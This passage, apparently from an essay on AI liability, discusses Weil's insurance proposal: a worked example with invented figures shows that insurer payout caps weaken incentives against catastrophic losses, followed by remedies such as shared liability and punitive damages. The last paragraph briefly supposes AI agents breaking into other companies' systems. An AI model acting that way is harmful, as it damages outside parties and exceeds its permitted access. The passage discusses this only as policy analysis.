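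The incentive fails for losses larger than the insurer can pay, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion, and a developer's model has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing $400 million of ordinary damage. The insurer bears the whole expected loss of $20 million a year. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year, but the insurer can lose at most its $2 billion, so it expects to lose only $2 million a year. If the premium matches the insurer's expected losses, the developer would save $20 million a year by preventing the ordinary damage but only $2 million by preventing the disaster.

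Weil acknowledges this gap and suggests several ways to narrow it. Insurers would have to publish their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Developers could share liability for one another's disasters, as American nuclear operators do. If each of six developers owed up to $15 billion, together they could pay $90 billion of the $100 billion loss, and each would have a reason to want its rivals to be careful. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers would pay for the risk before it led to a catastrophe. All of these would need new laws or new court decisions, and public oversight of the largest risks would still be necessary.

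Weil also argues that insurance against ordinary losses would reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, because better security and closer monitoring of AI agents help against both. This is probably true of agents that break into other companies' systems, since the victims can file claims. It is less true of a model that a developer uses only internally, to speed up its own research. Such a model may harm nobody outside the company for years, so the insurer would have few claims from which to learn what it had missed.
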